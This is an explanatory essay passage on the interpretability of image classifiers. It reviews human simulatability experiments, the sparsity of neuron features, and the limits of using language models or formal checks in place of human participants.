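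In the same study, switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the model's specialised parts raised its prediction error by only 2.9 percent. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that neurons gave as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders did. Researchers may therefore not need the autoencoder, a second network that adds its own hidden step.

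A small share of a large model's neurons can still be a large number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured the share of neurons that 23 language models needed for each piece of text, allowing each model the same 2.9 percent rise in error. Within the Gemma 3 family, this share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons. Even if each neuron had a perfectly clear meaning, there would be too many for a person to follow at once.

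### A network with readable parts that nobody could run

The linear pixel classifier for colour photographs has about 150 million weights, while InceptionV1 does the same job with about 7 million parameters. InceptionV1 uses most of its parameters repeatedly, at many positions in the image, so it needs around 1.5 billion multiplications and as many additions. A clerk would take 48 years to run the linear classifier by hand and about 475 years to run InceptionV1, so neither is simulatable in any useful sense.

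But their parts differ a great deal. In the linear classifier, each weight for "car" applies to the brightness of a single spot. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cars and receives positive weights from neurons for windows in its upper half and for wheels in its lower half. Someone who knows what a car looks like can judge whether each of those weights makes sense. Decomposability requires that people can make such judgments, which depends on the neurons at both ends of a weight having a meaning.

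If Cammarata's result for the retrained network holds up, most of the network's layers can be read in this way. That would make it more decomposable than a sum of pixels, even though a clerk could compute the sum by hand in an afternoon. A reader could also give the network a sparse last layer and trace a label back through a few neurons to the windows and wheels. Each step would leave out many smaller weights, though, so the reader would need to test whether those weights together could have changed the label.

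## Testing whether people can predict an image classifier

A person can find a pixel model's output by working through its arithmetic, but predicting the output means saying what it will be without doing that arithmetic. For example, a reader who has seen a linear classifier's ring of weights for 0 can guess how the classifier will treat an off-centre 0.

Researchers use "simulatable" in two senses. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* uses it to mean that a person can work through every calculation in a model. Most experiments with image classifiers test whether a person can predict the model's answer, because nobody can run a large neural network by hand. A person could be able to work through every calculation in a pixel model but unable to predict its answer without doing so.

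### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used two kinds of prediction test, both based on a 2017 proposal by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim. In forward simulation, a person sees an input, such as an image of a digit, and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the model's output for that input, then predicts the output for a changed version of it. For example, a person might see a digit that the model labeled a 4, then predict the model's label after the gap at the top is closed.

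In the original proposal, people saw an explanation of an input while predicting the model's output for that same input. This makes the test too easy for many explanations. LIME, for instance, shows the model's estimated probability for each answer, so participants can read the prediction off the explanation. Hase and Bansal therefore showed people explanations for one set of examples and tested them on another.

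Thirty-two students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics made 2,166 predictions. None of the tests used images. One model classified movie reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from a table of personal data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new inputs. Then they studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again.

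Before seeing any explanations, the students were right 62.7 percent of the time for reviews and 70.7 percent for the table. LIME raised their accuracy on the table by 11.3 percentage points. Explanations that showed a similar stored example raised accuracy on counterfactual questions by 9.5 points. None of the other improvements was statistically significant. The two significant results are weak evidence because Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons, and one in 20 would pass the usual threshold by chance if no explanation helped. Some of the improvement in the forward test could also come from studying the same examples twice.

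The students also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted the model better after explanations they had rated highly. So asking people whether a pixel model seems clear is a poor substitute for testing whether they can predict it.

### People can see what is in the picture

Prediction tests are generally harder to interpret for images than for a table of personal data, because people can often predict an accurate image classifier's output just by naming what is in the picture. Suppose a classifier is right on 95 percent of images, a person names the object correctly on 98 percent, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 0.95 × 0.98 = 93.1 percent of the images, so a person who has never heard of the classifier will still predict its output about 93 percent of the time.

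This method almost always fails on images that the classifier gets wrong. It succeeds only when the person makes the same mistake, which happens on at most 2 percent of those images.

The same applies to pixel models. The CART trees from the earlier comparison classified 88 percent of MNIST test images correctly. Someone who reads 98 percent of digits correctly would predict such a tree's output about 86 percent of the time by naming the digit they see, without looking at any of the tree's pixel tests.

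Now suppose an explanation is very good and lets people predict half of the classifier's mistakes, without making them worse on the other images. How good it looks depends on the test images (the table ignores the rare cases in which a person without the explanation happens to make the same mistake as the classifier):

| Test images | Just naming the object | With the explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
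| Ordinary mix, classifier right on 95% | 93.1% | 95.6% | 2.5 points |
| Balanced, classifier right on 50% | 49% | 74% | 25 points |

On its own, the 95.6 percent would mostly measure how well people recognize what is in the images. Researchers can correct for this by subtracting the score of people who got no explanation. They can also choose the test images so that the classifier is right on half of them, which keeps the gain from the explanation from being too small to detect. Hase and Bansal did both. With balanced images, the total score no longer shows how well people would predict the classifier in ordinary use, so it helps to report separate scores for the classifier's right and wrong answers.

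In *Won't you see my neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) asked 149 people to predict whether a classifier would label a photograph as related to baseball. The classifier was right on 14 of the 20 photographs in each round, and participants got feedback after every answer. Those who saw only the photographs labelled 98.1 percent of them correctly, but correctly predicted the classifier's label for only 12 to 13.4 of 20. They would have scored about 13.8 by always giving their own label, so trying to guess when the classifier would fail made their predictions worse.

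Another group also saw four photographs that the classifier's network treated as similar. In the last round this group averaged 14.3, just above the 14 that anyone could get by assuming the classifier is always right. But the extra photographs also affected the group's own labels, which were 98.9 percent correct in the first round, without those photographs, and about 93 percent in the next two.

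The 2 percent limit assumes that the person's errors are independent of the model's, which is often unrealistic. Both may misread a carelessly written 4 as a 9, in which case the person predicts the model's mistake without knowing anything about the model. Researchers therefore have to measure how well people predict the model without explanations instead of calculating it.

### What image experiments have found

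*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) used both remedies in the largest of these experiments on images, with 1,150 participants. People studied five photographs with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones, and did this three times. Some participants also saw importance maps while studying, but nobody saw a map for the new photographs. A control group saw maps that marked eye-catching areas and had nothing to do with the classifier.

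There were three tasks, each with two classes. In the first, the classifier told huskies from wolves, and the researchers had trained it on biased photographs so that it relied on the background, such as snow or grass. The second used leaves from two plant families that few people could tell apart. The third used two kinds of fox that an ordinary network often confused. The classifier was wrong on half of the photographs in the husky and fox tasks. The table shows average accuracy over the three rounds:

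| Task | No map | Unrelated map | Best of six map methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 61.6% | 58.6% | 82.5% |
| Leaves | 75.2% | 76.7% | 85.0% |
| Kit fox or red fox | 59.9% | 56.1% | 60.0% |

The maps helped most when the classifier's behaviour fitted a short rule. Someone who notices that the maps keep marking the snow can predict from the background instead of the animal. None of the six methods helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues think this is because a map shows where the classifier's evidence is but not what it is. Maps were less useful when the marked areas of the two classes looked alike. A pixel model gives the exact location of its evidence, so it may be least helpful in these cases.

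Colin and colleagues introduce their measure with the example of a linear classifier, which people often consider interpretable because they can picture it mentally and predict its output. They then say that a list of all a classifier's parameters would be complete but too complex to understand. A linear classifier with 7,840 weights fits both descriptions, but they didn't test one.

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, dealt with the eyesight problem by hiding the names of the classes. They ran 19 studies with 50 participants each, using bird species that few people can identify and a set of everyday photographs. In the main task, people saw a photograph with four unnamed classes, each with its own explanation, and picked the class they thought was correct. For two of the methods they also picked the class they thought the model had chosen. Guessing would be right 25 percent of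 the time. These are the results for birds:

| Method | Found the correct class (model right) | Found the model's answer (model right) | Found the model's answer (model wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM (heat map) | 71.2% | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| BagNet (heat map) | 45.6% | 50.4% | 30.0% |
| ProtoPNet (prototypes) | 54.5% | not tested | not tested |
| ProtoTree (tree of prototypes) | 33.8% | not tested | not tested |

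BagNet is the most similar to a linear pixel model. For each class, it scores every small region of the image, adds up the scores, and picks the class with the highest total. The heat maps show these scores, so people only had to find the reddest and least blue of four maps. Even when the model was right, they chose the correct map only half of the time. In a linear digit classifier, the products of pixels and weights would make similar pictures, but a reader would have to compare ten of them, each with up to 400 coloured dots.

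ProtoTree is a decision tree whose tests check whether an image contains something similar to a stored patch. Its 511 tests overwhelmed people in a pilot study, so Kim and colleagues showed participants most of the path and left only the last two tests for them to answer. The participants still did little better than guessing. They understood how trees work, since they answered 86.5 percent of the questions about a simple one correctly. But their ratings of how similar two patches looked had almost no relation to the model's scores (correlation 0.06). People will always agree with a pixel tree's tests, by contrast, but will learn nothing about the bird from them.

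The explanations also made people too trusting. When participants saw a single prediction with its explanation, they accepted 54 to 67 percent of the wrong predictions for birds, depending on the explanation method.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the design because participants had to give finely graded ratings, which tend to be unreliable, and couldn't see the similarity scores that the prototype models use. Colin and colleagues think it unfair to simplify some explanations before comparing them, because complexity is part of what makes an explanation hard to use. Participants also had the explanations in front of them while answering, so the scores measure how well they read an explanation, not whether they could predict the model on a new image without one. Nauta and Seifert (2023), in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype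 Image Classifiers*, are more hopeful about prototypes and expect scores to rise if models show several example patches for each prototype and locate them more precisely.

Rong, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *I-CEE*, tested whether choosing examples to suit the learner helps people predict a classifier's labels. Their 100 participants studied 20 explained images and then predicted the labels for 15 new ones. For traffic signs, people who got the tailored examples were 11.5 percent more accurate than people whose examples came from an existing method. For birds, the groups did not differ significantly overall. On the six bird photographs that the classifier got wrong, the groups scored 46.3 and 40.3 percent, a difference of less than half a photograph per person. Both groups saw explanations, so the experiment can't show whether either did better than people who saw none.

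### When people can see the weights

The classifiers in these experiments were neural networks, and participants saw only simplified accounts of them. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested what happens when people can see a whole model. In four experiments with 3,800 participants, a linear model estimated the prices of New York apartments from either two or eight features. Some people saw the model's weights, and others saw only its estimates. The two-feature and eight-feature versions gave the same estimates for nearly all the apartments.

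People predicted the model best when they could see the weights and there were only two features. They may have calculated some of their answers, since a sum with two terms is easy to estimate in one's head. When there were eight features, seeing the weights made people worse at predicting the model.

Seeing the weights also made it harder for people to correct the model's mistakes. The researchers included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model overpriced because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see this weight stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't, and also made worse estimates for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms.

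Later experiments suggest that the weights distracted people from the unusual apartment. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who saw the weights then corrected its mistakes better than earlier participants had. In the fourth, the difference almost disappeared when a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual.

People may avoid this effect with images, since they recognise a 3 at a glance and would probably notice if the model called it an 8. But if eight weights with obvious meanings were too many, 7,840 pixel weights are unlikely to help anyone predict the model's output.

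In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could predict a linear classifier closer in size to a pixel model. The classifier gives every word a weight and is trained to distinguish fake hotel reviews from real ones. People label about 60 percent of the reviews correctly and the model 88 percent, so people can't predict the model by judging the reviews themselves. During training, some participants saw the words highlighted according to their weights. In later tests without highlights, they predicted the model's answer correctly 54.5 percent of the time, compared with 53.1 percent for people who had never seen the weights.

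They did learn something about the model, though. When they had to edit a review to make the model less confident, they lowered its confidence by an average of 8.9 points, compared with 5.9 for the other group. Someone can know that a word counts towards "fake" without being able to add up the effects of a hundred words. A reader of a linear pixel model might likewise learn which areas of an image matter and still be unable to predict the total.

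### The missing experiment with pixels

No published experiment appears to have given people a complete pixel model and tested whether they could predict its answers for images. Researchers could easily run one by training a linear classifier and a decision tree on MNIST, then choosing test digits so that each model is right on half of them. All participants would study the same 20 digits with a model's answers. One group would get nothing else. A second would also get the whole model, with the linear classifier's weights shown as ten pictures or the tree shown as a diagram. A third would instead get a model trained on random labels, to check whether having something extra to look at makes people try harder.

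Participants would then have ten seconds to predict the model's answer for each new digit, too little time to make 20 comparisons. For some digits, they would see the model's answer and predict what the model would answer if the digit moved one pixel left or its strokes got thicker.

A second version would apply the same random rearrangement of pixels to the images and the model. People who calculate the model's output would do as well as before, because the arithmetic is the same, but people who rely on shapes would lose their advantage. Comparing the two versions would show how much the shapes had helped.

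With 30 people per group and 21 questions each, as in the experiments by Colin and colleagues, researchers could probably detect a gain of about ten points. The experiment would be affordable, since Kim and colleagues paid $70 for one of their studies with 50 participants. The pictures of the weights might help people predict the classifier's answers for digits that don't match their template. The tree diagram would probably help less, because it has no overall shape to compare with the digit. Both predictions are guesses, since no one has run the experiment.

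### Language models as participants

Some researchers replace the human participants with language models, which are cheaper and can answer thousands of questions. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) showed that these models can predict a classifier's answers without using the explanations they are given. The models predicted the answers of text classifiers in balanced tests, where always giving the true label would score 50 percent. With only the task and the class names, and no examples or explanations, they scored above 70 percent on several datasets.

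Half of the test consisted of texts the classifier got wrong. A perfect score on the other half adds only 50 points, so a stand-in that scored 70 percent matched at least 40 percent of the classifier's mistakes. Presumably the same ambiguous texts misled both models. Explanations changed the scores only slightly. Explicitly telling the stand-in to imitate the classifier generally made it less accurate.

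Hiding the class names caused a different problem, because an explanation can reveal them. If the classes are called Class 0 and Class 1, an explanation that mentions surgery shows that Class 0 means "surgeon", and the stand-in can go back to solving the task itself. Poché and colleagues built a useless explanation that only named the predicted class, and it beat all the real explanations. They recommend including a dummy explanation like this in every test, along with more cases where the classifier is wrong and tasks that the stand-in can't easily solve.

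Their experiments covered only text and fairly small language models, but larger models could make the problem worse because they solve more tasks unaided. Pixel models allow an even simpler shortcut, since a language model that can run code could execute a published pixel model and predict every answer. That would not show whether a person could predict them.

### Checking interpretability without people

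Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, propose to avoid most tests on people. Once researchers have decided what a given user needs, they argue, whether a model provides it is a formal property that they can prove or measure. They suggest three conditions for a user with limited time and a fixed vocabulary:

- The model and the user agree on what each concept means. If an apple gets bigger in the user's eyes, the model's value for "size" has to rise.
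- The concepts alone determine the output.
- The model combines the concepts in a way that is simple enough for the user to follow.

By their assessment, linear models and decision trees satisfy none of the three. Both depend on the assumption that their inputs are concepts the user already understands, which usually isn't true of images. This kind of check takes little effort and gives the same answer every time, and its result agrees with the earlier findings about pixels.

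But the result of a formal check depends on which words the researchers put in the user's vocabulary. If it includes "brightness at row 14, column 9", a small pixel tree satisfies all three conditions, because brightness means exactly the same thing to the user as it does in the model. Deciding whether that vocabulary is reasonable, or how many tests a person can follow, requires evidence about people. Barbiero and colleagues accept this, and leave to user studies both the choice of conditions and any claim that people can predict a model on new inputs. A formal check is therefore a good way to rule out models before spending money on participants, but a model that passes still has to be tested with people.

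### Human perception isn't transparent either

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* points out that human perception has none of the three forms of transparency. A radiologist who sees a fracture in an X-ray can give reasons afterwards, but Lipton warns that people may make decisions by one process and explain them by another.

Even so, people predict each other's perception very well because they see in much the same way. If two people each label 98 percent of a set of photographs correctly, they agree on at least 96 percent, so each can predict the other's labels from their own without knowing anything about the other's brain. Relying on their own perception misleads people about classifiers, because they expect a model to find a picture easy or hard for the same reasons they do.

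Lipton suggests that one reason to trust a model is that it makes mistakes only where people would too. Researchers can test this by comparing the model's errors with people's, without looking inside the model. Decision trees trained on MNIST would do badly on this test, since people can easily read most of the digits that the trees mislabel.

Requiring all three forms of transparency from anything that interprets images would therefore rule out radiologists as well as accurate neural networks. Lipton similarly argues that some objections to black boxes would exclude any model able to match people on complex tasks. A classifier may still deserve less trust than a radiologist, because people have a lifetime of experience with human mistakes, but few would guess that a network calls every image with three particular white pixels a 0. A classifier may also run in thousands of places and make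 the same mistake in all of them.

For perception, it makes more sense to ask whether people can learn to predict where a classifier will fail. Participants in the husky experiment came fairly close to doing this. After studying 15 photographs with the most helpful maps, and without ever seeing the classifier's weights, they correctly predicted 84 percent of its answers in a test where it was wrong half the time.
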